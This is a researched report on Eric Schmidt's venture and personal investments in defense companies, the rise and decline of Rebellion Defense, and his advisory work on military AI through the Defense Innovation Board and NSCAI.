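# Innovation Endeavors, Rebellion Defense and Eric Schmidt's Advocacy for Military AI

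## Innovation Endeavors and Schmidt's other ways of backing defense companies

Eric Schmidt was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, then executive chairman of Google and later of its parent company, Alphabet, until around the start of 2018. In 2010, he and the Israeli entrepreneur Dror Berman founded Innovation Endeavors, a venture capital firm based in Palo Alto, California. The firm was an early investor in Rebellion Defense, a Washington company founded in 2019 to sell AI software to the military, and Schmidt sat on Rebellion's board. In overlapping years, he chaired two official bodies that urged the US government to adopt more military AI: the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside experts who advise the Secretary of Defense, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress created.

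Schmidt has other ways of investing in defense companies, and news reports often don't distinguish between them. They differ in whose money is invested and who chooses the companies, which matters for any argument about conflicts of interest.

### The firm and its funds

Innovation Endeavors describes itself as an early-stage firm, meaning that it tends to invest when a company is new and has little or no revenue. It calls its thesis "Super Evolution". In *A Super Evolution is Coming*, Berman wrote that cheap sensors produce data about the physical world, computers everywhere can process it, and robots and gene editing let people act on the results. According to Berman, companies that combine the three can run many more experiments, so development that used to take years takes days. Berman expected this to change farming, logistics, healthcare, computing, finance and transportation, but did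 not list defense.

The firm's funds have grown. Berman announced the third, of $333 million, in that post, eight years after the founding. The fourth was $500 million, according to CTech's *With the Super Evolution, companies are moving at a pace* (2021). The fifth closed in January 2024 at $630 million and was the largest to that point, according to *Innovation Endeavors Closes $630 Million Fund V* (2024), a press release from Innovation Endeavors' lawyers, Cooley.

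### How a venture firm makes money

A venture firm mostly invests other people's money. Outside investors, called limited partners, promise a fixed amount to a fund and pay it in over several years, and the firm's own partners choose the companies. Limited partners are often institutions. Weiss (2026) reported in *Framework Ventures raises $400 million for fourth fund* that the San Francisco firm's backers included an Ivy League endowment, sovereign wealth funds and funds that invest only in other funds. The managers typically take a yearly fee of around 2 percent of the fund and around 20 percent of any profit, and the rest goes to the limited partners. The fund realizes its profit on a startup only at an exit, when another company buys the startup or its shares start trading on a stock market.

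Until then, a startup depends on funding rounds, in which it sells new shares. The rounds are called, in order, seed, Series A, Series B and so on. The share price in the latest round implies a valuation for the whole company. If investors pay $20 million for a fifth of a startup, its valuation is $100 million, even though nobody has offered to buy all of it at that price. The investor who leads a round negotiates the price and often gets a seat on the board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive and votes on budgets and any sale of the company.

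A startup with a committed customer can sell its shares at a higher price in the next funding round, which raises the value of earlier investors' stakes, at least on paper. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, wrote in its May 2022 report *Eric Schmidt’s Hidden Influence Over US Defense Spending* that even the prospect of a defense contract could bring early investors outsized gains.

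### What Schmidt owns of it

Schmidt was the only investor in the firm's first two funds, so any profit on them was his, apart from whatever share the managers took. The third fund was the first to take outside money. From then on, Berman wrote, Schmidt was a co-founder, a "non-managing member" (a part-owner who does not run the business) and the fund's anchor investor (one who commits a large sum, usually early, which helps to attract others). VentureBeat had reported the same titles when the firm merged with Marker LLC, an investor with offices in New York and Israel. It named Berman and three other founding partners as the leaders of the combined team.

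So Schmidt gains when the firm's companies do well. The amount is only partly on record, because Berman gave no figure for Schmidt's share of the third fund and it is unclear how much of the fourth and fifth is his money. The titles also suggest that Berman and his partners pick the investments. Schmidt could still have recommended some, and the partners presumably listened to him, since he founded the firm and supplied all its money for the first eight years.

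Rebellion was founded in 2019, after the third fund, so Innovation Endeavors' stake in it probably belonged to outside investors as well as to Schmidt.

### How a startup sells to the Pentagon

A startup's first military sale is often a pilot contract, a small, short purchase to try the product. In the long run, the startup needs a program of record, which has its own continuing line in the defense budget. Moving from one to the other is slow even when the trial goes well, because the Pentagon plans its budgets about two years ahead and Congress votes on the money each year. The officers who liked a product may therefore have no funds to buy more of it.

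People in the business call this gap the "valley of death". Garfinkle (2026), in *The defense tech boom has become a bubble*, judged it easily long enough to put a company out of business. A startup can still get far without crossing it, and her example is Shield AI, a drone maker with military contracts and a valuation of $12.7 billion that still had no program of record in July 2026. Trae Stephens, a co-founder of the weapons company Anduril, told her that a startup could end up spending millions of dollars a month with no production contract.

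Venture investors provide most of the money during the wait. Garfinkle reported that they put a record $19.8 billion into defense technology in the first quarter of 2026, up from $5.7 billion in the same quarter two years earlier. Dan Berkenstock and Maggie Gray argue in the Hoover Institution's *Venture Capital and National Security* that this benefits the military, because private investors carry much of the early cost and risk of new systems. Carrying that cost and risk also gives investors a strong interest in the Pentagon buying faster.

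### Schmidt's money outside the firm

Schmidt also invests in his own name and through Hillspire, the family office that manages his family's fortune. Hillspire, founded in 2006, has backed more than 22 AI companies since 2019. The military startups Schmidt has backed include Rebellion and Istari. The Tech Transparency Project also lists Tomorrow Ventures, another investment firm he founded, which held nearly a million shares in the chipmaker Navitas, and Steel Perlot, an investment fund where he was executive chairman.

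Schmidt may have had two separate financial interests in Rebellion Defense, one personal and one through Innovation Endeavors. According to the Tech Transparency Project, he invested in the company individually. ExecutiveBiz's *AI Startup Rebellion Defense Brings in $150M*, relaying a report by the news site Axios, named Innovation Endeavors among the investors in the company's Series B round. A report that mentions only "Schmidt's stake" could mean either investment.

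Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy Schmidt founded in 2017, pays for things like academic research fellowships. Grants give a donor no shares to profit from, though the Tech Transparency Project calls Schmidt Futures an investment fund in one passage. Schmidt also founded and chairs a policy group, the Special Competitive Studies Project. Neither organization is a way of owning defense companies, but both may affect government views of those companies.

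Schmidt's role in America's Frontier Fund is less clear. Its founders set it up in late 2021 to combine public, private and charitable money for investments in technologies such as microelectronics and AI. The Tech Transparency Project found that a 2022 draft press release listed Schmidt under "Board of Directors and anchor funders", while the board list on the fund's website left him out. Fortune (2026) said Schmidt and the investor Peter Thiel backed the fund. It also reported that in early 2025 the Pentagon named the fund as an addition to a program that commits government capital to venture funds. This is a more direct link between Schmidt's money and the Pentagon's than any known for Innovation Endeavors' own funds.

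Schmidt also holds senior positions at some companies himself. He has been chief executive of the rocket maker Relativity Space since March 2025, when he acquired a controlling stake. He has also chaired SandboxAQ, a quantum computing and AI company that split off from Alphabet in 2022.

### The firm's other defense holdings

Besides Rebellion, Machina Labs and Planet Labs stand out among Innovation Endeavors' investments for their military or intelligence customers. There may well be others, since the firm had invested in 115 companies and exited 34 of them by early 2024. Those figures come from Startupim's *Innovation Endeavors News*, which is an aggregator's summary and therefore not an ideal source.

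Machina Labs, in Los Angeles, uses robot arms and AI to shape sheet metal without the costly dies that factories normally need. Innovation Endeavors led its Series A round, according to the startup's lawyers at Fenwick, and then co-led the $32 million Series B with Nvidia's venture arm (Wessling, 2023, *Machina Labs brings in $32M for robotic sheet metal forming*).

Machina had completed pilots with NASA and the Air Force by the time it announced its Series A on PR Newswire. In April 2025 the Air Force bought a second machine from the company to make replacement parts for grounded aircraft, and Machina Labs (2025) reported $14 million in defense contracts to date. Investors had put in $45 million by October 2023, which suggests that they funded more of the company's early years than defense contracts did.

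Defense is now a main market for Machina. Woven Capital's *Machina Labs Raises $124 Million to Scale Manufacturing Infrastructure* (2026), which announced the company's Series C, called defense "a core focus" and described work on metal structures for missiles and hypersonic weapons, as well as car panels for Toyota. It named the venture arm of Lockheed Martin, the largest US arms maker, as an investor, but did not name Innovation Endeavors, which may have kept its earlier shares without buying more.

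Planet Labs operates a fleet of small satellites that photograph the Earth's whole landmass every day. Innovation Endeavors lists it among its investments. Berman's post on the third fund named government first among the users of Planet's images, followed by mapping, humanitarian and agricultural customers. The venture firm DCVC lists security, intelligence gathering and environmental monitoring as uses for the images. Planet is a data company, and defense was a side market by Berman's description, but that description is old and the balance may have shifted since.

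Planet was already in the portfolio when the third fund opened, so Schmidt's money alone probably paid for the original stake. It is unclear whether the firm still holds that stake. The list that includes Planet also includes Uber and SoFi, which Startupim counts among the exits, so a company's presence there shows only that the firm once invested in it.

Other companies in the portfolio have military links but are not military businesses. Team8, which the firm helped to build in Israel, starts cybersecurity companies and is led by a former commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. Berman described its work as protecting organizations from hackers, with partners such as AT&T and Microsoft. Gatik's founders competed in robotics challenges run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, before they turned to self-driving freight.

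Innovation Endeavors has shown more interest in defense lately, but calling it a defense investor would be a stretch. In September 2023 it announced the hiring of Josh Berglund in a post on "bridging technology, defense and progress", and a later recruit, Tomás Álvarez Belón, invests partly in "dual-use" companies, which sell to both civilian and military buyers. But when the fifth fund closed, Berman told Fierce Biotech that biotech was a top priority, and one of his partners said he would not be surprised if a third of the money went to the life sciences (*Ex-Google CEO's early-stage fund adds $630M with new biotech bets at forefront*).

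### Perennial Autonomy

Schmidt's own drone business is much more military than that. He founded Perennial Autonomy in 2023, two years after NSCAI closed. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) gives the company's former name as Swift Beat and lists it among the key players in Ukraine's use of AI at the front. Other accounts trace the company to a Schmidt venture called White Stork.

Its best-known product is Merops, a system that launches small interceptor drones to destroy attack drones in flight. Ukrainian forces were the first intended users. A photograph at the top of Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, shows a Merops interceptor at a NATO live-fire demonstration in Poland in November 2025.

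In 2026 the Pentagon awarded Perennial a contract for counter-drone systems worth up to $500 million over three years. It is an "indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity" (IDIQ) contract, according to the company's announcement in UAS Magazine, *Perennial Autonomy awarded $500 million IDIQ contract to deliver counter-drone systems*. Such a contract sets a ceiling on orders and guarantees only a minimum, so actual sales could be far lower than $500 million.

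Perennial also makes attack drones, which it entered in the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition. The Pentagon launched the program in December 2025 and plans to spend $1 billion on it, aiming to acquire more than 200,000 cheap drones by 2027. Military operators fly the competing drones in trials called Gauntlets, the program ranks them, and companies with higher scores get larger orders. This differs from the usual slow path from pilot contract to program of record. Experts see a broader change in how the Pentagon buys from startups, according to *How startups are reshaping the Pentagon's drone industry* (Terrill, 2026).

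The second Gauntlet took place at Fort Carson, Colorado, in the late summer of 2026. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reported that operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 types of drone from 19 companies. All 11 types in the long-distance test reached 15 kilometers, whereas only 24 percent of drones in the first Gauntlet reached 10. Perennial came first in "deep strike", which tests attacks from beyond the range of enemy defenses. Neros, another California startup, won the close-quarters category and came third in deep strike.

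Startups competing for $300 million in contracts needed drones that flew well and complied with a rule against Chinese-made parts. Most failed to meet the parts rule, according to The Information's *Drone Startups Backed By Eric Schmidt and the Trump Family Win*.

According to *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (Terrill, 2026), the Pentagon then ordered 8,000 drones from Perennial and 14,000 from Neros, out of about 60,000 it planned to buy from the leading companies. That is a sizable order for a three-year-old company, but it isn't a program of record, and the competition is due to end in the fall of 2027.

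Terrill names Schmidt as Perennial's founder and The Insider calls it his company, but he may have co-investors, and a private company need not publish a list of its shareholders. Innovation Endeavors does not name Perennial in its partial list of investments, and the reports on Perennial's contracts do not mention the firm. Unless a shareholder list shows otherwise, Perennial's Pentagon orders count as Schmidt's business and not the firm's.

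## Rebellion Defense: its funding, products and contracts

Unlike Perennial, Rebellion Defense took money from both Innovation Endeavors and Schmidt. Chris Lynch, the chief executive, founded it in 2019 with Nicole Camarillo and Oliver Lewis. Lynch, a Seattle entrepreneur, had gone to the Pentagon in 2015 to start the Defense Digital Service, a team of technology-industry engineers who worked on the department's software problems. The team ran Hack the Pentagon, which paid outside hackers to report security flaws, and helped launch JEDI, a $10 billion cloud computing project that the Pentagon later canceled. Camarillo had been chief strategist at US Army Cyber Command and Lewis had been deputy director of Britain's Government Digital Service, according to Nextgov's *Defense Tech Startup Led by Former Government Leaders Reaches $1 Billion Valuation* (2021).

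### The first investors

Lynch named his backers in a launch interview with Defense One, *Pentagon’s Former Top Hacker Wants His Startup to Inject Some Silicon Valley*. The venture firms Innovation Endeavors and Venrock co-led the investment, and Schmidt had a seat on the board. Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture firm, also took part. GeekWire later reported that Kleiner Perkins and Lupa Systems, James Murdoch's investment company, were backers too.

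Several venture firms invested in Rebellion's launch, so some accounts are wrong to credit all of the money to Schmidt. Those accounts put the total at $63 million, but the figure has no clear original source, and Lynch gave no total in the interview.

Innovation Endeavors co-led the funding round, so it was more than a minor investor. It is unclear whether Schmidt held his board seat on the firm's behalf or because of his own investment.

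Rebellion paid for its own product development and hoped to sell finished software to the military by subscription, whereas traditional contractors often have the government pay for development. Lynch also chose to sell almost entirely to defense customers, and told Nextgov that he didn't see why investors expected startups to be dual-use. These choices made Rebellion unusually dependent on the Pentagon's buying schedule, and it relied mostly on its investors' money while it waited for orders.

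### The 2021 funding round

In September 2021 Rebellion announced that it had raised more than $150 million in its Series B. Insight Partners and Venrock led the round, and Innovation Endeavors, Lupa Systems and Declaration Partners also invested, according to ExecutiveBiz. The valuation was $1.15 billion, which many reports round to $1 billion. At that valuation, the investors in the round bought roughly an eighth of the company.

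Schmidt was still on the board. Nick Sinai, a former White House technology official who advised Insight Partners, was about to join him there.

Neither ExecutiveBiz nor Nextgov reported how much each investor contributed to the $150 million, and the sizes of the firm's stake and Schmidt's personal stake remain undisclosed. Both invested early, presumably at a much lower share price, so the round would have considerably raised the paper value of their holdings.

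The company had about 160 employees at the time, up from just over 60 the year before, and about 300 by September 2022.

### What Iris and Nova do

Iris is for military staff who receive more information than they can monitor. It uses machine learning on sensor readings and other mission data to recognize objects and track their movements. It also predicts what the objects may do next and directs the operator's attention to the most likely threats. A ship's crew might use such a tool to tell a fishing boat from a warship. Rebellion Defense says Iris can follow thousands of potential threats and help commanders plan against them. Customers can add it to their existing military systems without replacing them.

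Nova tests computer security by imitating attackers on the customer's own network. It finds weaknesses and identifies the ones that would do the most harm to the customer's work. When Rebellion Defense announced a sale to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, it argued that human testers doing the same work could never match the scale of an automated system. In 2024 the company won an Air Force subcontract for continuous testing of web applications.

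Seven former Rebellion employees spoke anonymously for Jonathan Guyer's December 2022 Vox article, *Inside the chaos at Washington’s most connected military tech startup*. Three said that Nova worked, and the Air Force, the Naval Postgraduate School and US Special Operations Command had bought licenses. Two said that the military was not using any Rebellion product in field operations, but the company disputed this.

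The employees also questioned whether Rebellion was really an AI company. One former engineer told Vox, "They don’t really have any AI products." Another said that the company did use AI but that none of it was valuable. Many of the products relied on data processing, which can be useful without being AI. A spokesperson called the technology "proven".

### The early contracts

Rebellion's early pitch to investors drew on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that began in 2017 and used AI to sort drone footage. Google had worked on Maven but declined to renew its contract after thousands of employees protested. Lynch thought Google should have stood by the work. Rebellion described itself in one pitch deck as "an unconstrained ‘Project Maven’".

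In early 2021 Rebellion won a $700,000 Maven subcontract to analyze captured enemy material, such as data from fighters' phones. It pledged to put in five or six times that amount, hoping that success would bring larger orders. Former employees told Vox that the developers were unhappy with the terms and with how little data they could see, and that the company eventually stopped this part of the work.

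A related job, worth $650,000, was to add color to satellite images so that AI could label them more easily. The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center hired Rebellion to do something similar for $600,000. According to a former senior official, that experiment failed and the Pentagon ended the contract. Rebellion disputed this account but would not discuss the details.

These were all pilot-sized sums. Vox counted about $5.5 million in public US military contracts for Rebellion in 2022, compared with about $105 million for Two Six Technologies, another defense software company, and $16 million for BigBear, an AI company with similar funding to Rebellion's.

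Some of Vox's sources also complained that staff had put classified material on Slack and in Google documents. The company replied that it "strictly complies" with government rules. One former employee said that colleagues had asked for a pledge not to sell to law enforcement or Saudi Arabia and that leaders would not take a firm stance. Rebellion pointed to the ethical principles on its website. A year earlier, Lynch had told Nextgov that he and the staff met monthly to discuss which projects they would refuse.

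The harshest comparison in the coverage was with Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company. *The Dangerous Mess at a Defense Tech Startup* (Patja, McBrien and Guyer, 2022) used the comparison to introduce a podcast about the investigation. In the Vox article, the comparison came from one anonymous former employee, who was complaining that Rebellion kept raising money, and Vox did not report fraud.

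### The missed contract

Fortune investigated the company in 2023. Two online summaries of its article, both apparently machine-written, agree on the main events but differ on one important figure.

According to the longer summary, *Military AI Startup Rebellion Defense*, the company's leaders had assured staff that a Pentagon contract worth tens of millions of dollars was nearly certain. The contract was for a "tactical threat awareness" tool that would use AI to help with battlefield decisions, and Rebellion had put together a team of engineers to build it. In March 2023, Lynch told an all-hands meeting that the contract had fallen through. The company then laid off about 90 people, many of them recent hires. That was perhaps 30 percent of the workforce, based on the previous September's figure of 300.

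Rebellion let most of its UK staff go in the fall of 2022, according to Vox. In March 2023 it announced new work for Britain's Ministry of Defence, but by September it had also closed its UK operation.

Lynch lost his job at the board's request. Barry Sowerwine was interim chief executive by May 30, according to *All Articles*, Rebellion Defense's dated list of company news. Lynch had left the company by September. He remained one of its largest shareholders, according to a summary from Best of AI. It is unclear whether Schmidt was still on the board when it removed Lynch.

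### Comparing the valuation with the contracts

Earlier in 2023, Lynch had forecast contracts worth between $50 million and almost $100 million for the year. Insiders put the real total at about $20 million, and publicly listed contracts came to $7.2 million. Contracting experts told Vox that a company would need about $100 million of government work over time to justify a valuation like Rebellion's.

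| Contracts | Amount | $1.15 billion valuation divided by that amount |
|---|---|---|
| Public US military contracts, 2022 (Vox) | $5.5 million | 209 |
| Publicly listed contracts (Fortune) | $7.2 million | 160 |
| Total for 2023, according to insiders (Fortune) | about $20 million | 58 |
| Lynch's forecast for 2023 (Fortune) | $50 million to almost $100 million | 23 to about 12 |
| Work needed to justify the valuation (Vox's experts) | about $100 million | about 12 |

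Even by the $20 million figure, Rebellion had only a fifth of the business needed to justify its valuation. Young startups are normally valued highly relative to their current business because investors pay for expected growth. But Rebellion's investors set its valuation in 2021, and two years later most of that growth had not happened.

The summaries differ on which period the $7.2 million covers. Best of AI gives it for 2023 alone, and the longer summary gives it for 2022 and 2023 together. If it covers two years, the average was $3.6 million a year and the valuation was about 320 times that. Vox's count for 2022 is compatible with either reading.

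Public contract listings understate how much a company like Rebellion sells to governments. When it works as a subcontractor, the main listing is in the prime contractor's name. Vox obtained one unpublished contract on which Rebellion's share was $633,600, for modernizing surveillance systems at Special Operations Command. Sales through a reseller can also appear under the reseller's name. Sales to the British government don't appear in US records, and the details of classified work are often secret.

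But hidden work may not explain the whole gap between $7.2 million and $20 million. The $20 million is "total contract value", which can include payments due in later years, while public records often show only the money the government has committed so far. According to Best of AI, many of Rebellion's agreements with agencies were free trials that the agencies later dropped. Those trials would have added nothing to either figure.

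### Management's reply

Rebellion told Vox in 2022 that it had "paying customers across all of our products" and was growing rapidly, but did not name the customers. A year later its spokesperson, Gia DeHart, said the Pentagon had still not awarded the contract Rebellion had missed to anyone. She called it an example of the trouble startups have getting the Pentagon to adopt new technology.

This defense is partly fair. If no rival won the contract, the tool may simply have stalled in the "valley of death" between prototype and production contract. But Lynch's forecast seems to have depended heavily on that one sale. A $30 million contract would have raised the year's total from $20 million to the bottom of his range. A company that knew how slowly the Pentagon buys could have planned for a delay.

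Rebellion Defense credited Sowerwine with a 50 percent rise in annual revenue, and Best of AI reported a 50 percent rise in annual contract value. If the contract figure refers to the same $20 million, the previous year's total was about $13 million. An anonymous investor said that Rebellion had enough money to last "multiple years".

### Ben FitzGerald and the Navy

Rebellion announced Ben FitzGerald as its new chief executive in December 2023, and he took over in January 2024. According to Rebellion Defense's biography of him, *Ben FitzGerald*, he had been an early investor, had participated in the board since 2019 and was executive chair from May 2023. He was also a partner at Lupa Systems, one of Rebellion's investors. He had worked on Pentagon purchasing, first on the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee and then as a senior official in the Pentagon's acquisition office.

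Under FitzGerald, the company announced three pieces of Navy business. In February 2024 it joined Project Overmatch, the Navy's part of a Pentagon effort to connect all the armed services' sensors and weapons. Rebellion's engineers were to work alongside the project's staff and build custom software. The work was a subcontract under Fuse, a design company, and aimed first to demonstrate what the software could do.

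The second contract was for Iris itself. In March 2024, after a competition, the Navy office that manages combat systems for ships chose Rebellion Defense to improve target recognition. The office expanded the contract in April 2025, and Rebellion counted the expansion as its third Navy win in a year.

The company gave no dollar amounts when it announced the Overmatch work and the 2025 expansion, so it is hard to tell how far they made up for the contract it missed in 2023. Repeat business is a better sign than a dropped trial, and FitzGerald said the new phase would build on early momentum. He also said he looked forward to delivering Iris "in an operational environment", which suggests the Navy was not yet using it in regular operations. Rebellion did not describe any of the Navy work as a program of record.

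Rebellion's software became easier for agencies to buy in February 2025, when the Pentagon listed Iris on Tradewinds, its marketplace for AI products that have already been through a competitive assessment. The listing allows Rebellion to sell Iris there but does not commit any agency to buy it. Rebellion presented the listing as a sign of the Pentagon's interest in commercial AI.

### The company in 2026

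As of 2026, Rebellion's website uses the name Rebellion Industries, and Shu Chowdhury signs its mission statement as founder and chief executive. The main product is now Argus, a small radar for detecting drones, hypersonic weapons, rough seas and bad weather. The company wants to protect data centers, power lines and oil rigs as well as military sites. Parts of the mission statement are in the future tense, so the full system may not be ready.

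The older version of the site is now at an archive address, and neither version explains why. The move alone does not show that the company closed or changed hands. The archived pages already advertise Argus, so the company changed its business before the move. They also list Prism, which combines data from more than 40 sensor feeds, and Iris, now described as an operator's console. Nova is not in this product line.

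Other archived pages describe "an old name given new meaning" and a newly formed team that includes engineers from Aegis, the Navy's missile defense system. The same archive still includes FitzGerald's biography as chief executive, and its latest news item is from April 2025, so the change of direction probably came later.

Rosemont Associates' *Lobbying Registration* (2026), a disclosure the lobbying firm filed with Congress, is the best dated evidence that the business is active. The firm began representing "Rebellion Defense LLC" of Washington, a developer of radar and software for military and commercial use, on February 15, 2026. One of its two lobbyists for the company is Robert Torricelli, a former US senator. So the old name was still in use after the company changed its products.

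*Rebellion Industries*, a profile on the job site Remote First Jobs, lists 2025 as the founding year and a staff of 11 to 50. The profile is weak evidence, but if the staff figure is right, the business is a small fraction of its size in 2022.

The change could be a renaming, a sale or a new company that took over the old one's name and some of its products. Chowdhury's title of founder points to a new company, while the website, the Iris name and the lobbying client point to continuity. Schmidt and Innovation Endeavors could have kept their shares after a renaming, but in a sale they may have recovered only part of their money, or none of it.

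## What Schmidt advised the government to do about military AI

Schmidt chaired the Defense Innovation Board from 2016 to September 2020 and NSCAI from 2019 until it closed in October 2021, so he was advising the government on military AI throughout Rebellion's first two years. Neither body could buy weapons or give the Pentagon orders, and their advice became policy only when the Pentagon, the president or Congress acted on it.

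### The Defense Innovation Board

Defense Secretary Ash Carter created the board in 2016 to bring Silicon Valley's methods to the Pentagon. Its members came from companies, universities and research institutes. They included Michael Bloomberg and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, according to Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026). The board usually met in public and reported to the Secretary, who could adopt its advice without waiting for Congress.

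One early proposal was a central office for AI. The Pentagon opened its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018, and Schmidt later said that the board had "a little bit of a role in suggesting and promoting" it, according to CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown*. The same center hired Rebellion for a satellite-image experiment.

The board's best-known work on AI is a set of ethical principles. Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, traced the project to a request from the Secretary of Defense in 2018. It took 15 months. The board held public sessions at two universities, consulted more than 100 experts and tested the draft against intelligence about how AI might be used in war. In the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, published in October 2019, it proposed that military AI should be:

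- **Responsible:** people exercise "appropriate levels of judgment" and answer for the results.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would harm people.
- **Traceable:** technical staff understand how a system works and can audit its data and design.
- **Reliable:** each system has a defined use, and the department tests its safety and security within that use.
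- **Governable:** a system can detect and avoid unintended harm, and people or automatic controls can switch it off if it misbehaves.

The Pentagon adopted five principles based on the board's in February 2020, and they cover both combat and non-combat systems, according to the U.S. Army's *DOD adopts 5 principles of artificial intelligence ethics*. The Pentagon softened some of the wording, for example by promising to "minimize" unintended bias where the board had written "avoid".

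The principles were open to interpretation, since "appropriate" judgment could mean approving every shot or approving a whole mission. The board's 12 supporting recommendations were more concrete and included better testing, benchmarks that compare AI with human performance, and a ranking of AI uses by risk so that the military could adopt mature tools quickly in low-risk jobs and be more careful elsewhere.

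After Schmidt left, the Defense Innovation Board kept pressing for changes that would help startups. Its *Scaling Nontraditional Defense Innovation* (2025) proposed replacing rigid programs of record with a "capability-of-record", in which officials oversee a portfolio of products and can move money between them.

The board no longer exists as a separate body. On January 29, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth approved its merger with the older Defense Science Board into a new Science, Technology, and Innovation Board, as the War Department (2026) announced. The new board's May 2026 meeting was closed to the public, according to the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026).

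Defense One reported that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy does not mention the ethics principles. The strategy instead tells officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services.

### NSCAI's members and mandate

Congress created NSCAI in Section 1051 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019, part of a series of annual laws that set much of US military policy. The commission's mandate was to recommend ways to advance AI for national security and to address ethics and the risks of military use. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the 15 commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021).

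Several commissioners worked for companies that sold technology to the government. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andrew Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz was a senior scientist at Microsoft, and Andrew Moore led AI at Google's cloud business. Others had worked in defense, including the vice chair, Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense.

The commission issued interim reports and memos from 2019 on, before its final report. It also supplied draft bills and executive orders that officials could use directly. According to NSCAI's *Preface* to the final report, Congress had already adopted a number of the commission's proposals in the defense act for fiscal 2021. FedScoop called the commission "a powerful voice" in the Pentagon's work on AI.

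All 15 members agreed on the final report, published in March 2021, so its proposals were not Schmidt's alone. The opening letter, which he and Work signed, is the closest the report comes to a personal statement.

### China and the spending targets

In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications". The commission thought China could overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within ten years if trends did not change. It also warned that the US military could lose its technical advantage in the same period.

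The commission wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, its main deadline. For the military, this meant troops would have basic digital skills and the software and infrastructure to use AI in training, exercises and operations.

The spending figures are easy to confuse, because some are yearly rates and others are totals:

| Proposal | Amount |
|---|---|
| Expanding federal AI research, as a "down payment" | $40 billion |
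| Non-defense AI research | $32 billion a year by 2026 |
| Pentagon AI research | $8 billion a year by 2025 |
| A new National Technology Foundation | $20 billion a year eventually |
| Computer chip manufacturing in the US | perhaps $35 billion |

The Pentagon figure comes from the American Institute of Physics, and the foundation's budget comes from NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021). Schmidt and Work expected the federal government to spend much more eventually, "hundreds of billions" of dollars over the coming years. They compared this with the interstate highways, for which Congress committed $10 billion in 1956, or about $96 billion in 2021 dollars.

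Congress did not meet the research target, which was to double non-defense spending every year, reaching $16 billion in fiscal 2025. The government spent about $3.3 billion that year, according to CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*.

### Faster purchasing and AI on the battlefield

NSCAI's *Final Report* called for "more agile acquisition, budget, and oversight processes". It recommended that the Pentagon give up older systems poorly suited to AI-enabled warfare and put the money into new ones, and that senior officials accept more uncertainty and risk when pursuing new technology. These changes would help startups stuck between a pilot contract and a program of record.

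Part of this advice has since become Pentagon policy. Hegseth's purchasing reforms put commercial products first and manage programs as portfolios, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth*. But those reforms came years after the commission closed, and many other people had asked for similar ones.

The commission also advised the military to use AI in targeting. Information about a target usually passes from a sensor through a series of people to whoever can fire on it. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* predicted that AI would automate some of these steps and combine data from many sensors, making strikes faster and identifying targets more accurately. The commission asked the Pentagon to design a joint network for this by the end of 2021. The Pentagon was already working toward one.

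### Autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* argued that properly designed and tested weapons could comply with the laws of war if a human commander or operator authorized their use.

Once that human had authorized an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon could complete it by itself, without approval at each step. The commission thought the right amount of supervision depended on the setting. A weapon operating for a long time in a city might need frequent human approval, while one underwater, where there are few civilians and conditions are predictable, might need less.

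The commission gave three reasons against a treaty banning autonomous weapons. Countries had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon was, despite discussing it at the United Nations since 2014. Nobody could check compliance without inspecting the code in other countries' weapons, which those countries would be unlikely to allow. And Russia and China would probably violate the treaty, so it would mostly restrain the United States and its allies. The commission left room for narrower agreements if they could be verified.

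The commission made an exception for nuclear weapons. It wanted the United States to state publicly that only humans can authorize their use, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. It still wanted AI to help with early warning of an attack.

### From recommendation to law

Three of the commission's requests have counterparts in law, although its influence is clearer in some than in others.

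The commission's advice and the law match most closely on military planning. The commission asked the Pentagon to set performance goals for "AI and digital readiness" by the end of 2021. Section 226 of the defense act for fiscal 2022 told the Secretary of Defense to review possible uses of AI and set performance objectives for adopting it.

Congress created an incentive program for chip factories in Section 9902 of the fiscal 2021 act, two months before the final report. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave the program $39 billion, slightly more than Schmidt and Work had suggested. Chipmakers and many members of Congress had also wanted the money, so the funding would probably have passed in some form without NSCAI.

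Human control of nuclear weapons was already US policy in 2021, so the commission was asking the government to affirm an existing rule. The United States, Britain and France made a similar commitment in 2022, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed human control in Lima in 2024, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recounts. Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 act also calls for keeping a human in the loop, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*.

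### Which recommendations could have helped Rebellion

Most of the advice would have helped AI companies in general, or companies quite unlike Rebellion. A few recommendations were closely related to Rebellion's products Iris, which interprets sensor data, and Nova, which tests network security.

| Recommendation | Effect on the market for AI software | Fit with Rebellion's products |
|---|---|---|
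| Pentagon AI center | Larger, because it added a buyer | No particular product |
| Ethics principles | Little change, though testing adds costs for sellers | None |
| Civilian research money | Indirect, mainly through universities and cloud computing | None |
| Pentagon research money | Larger | Could pay for work like Iris, among much else |
| Chip factories | Indirect, through a safer supply of chips | None |
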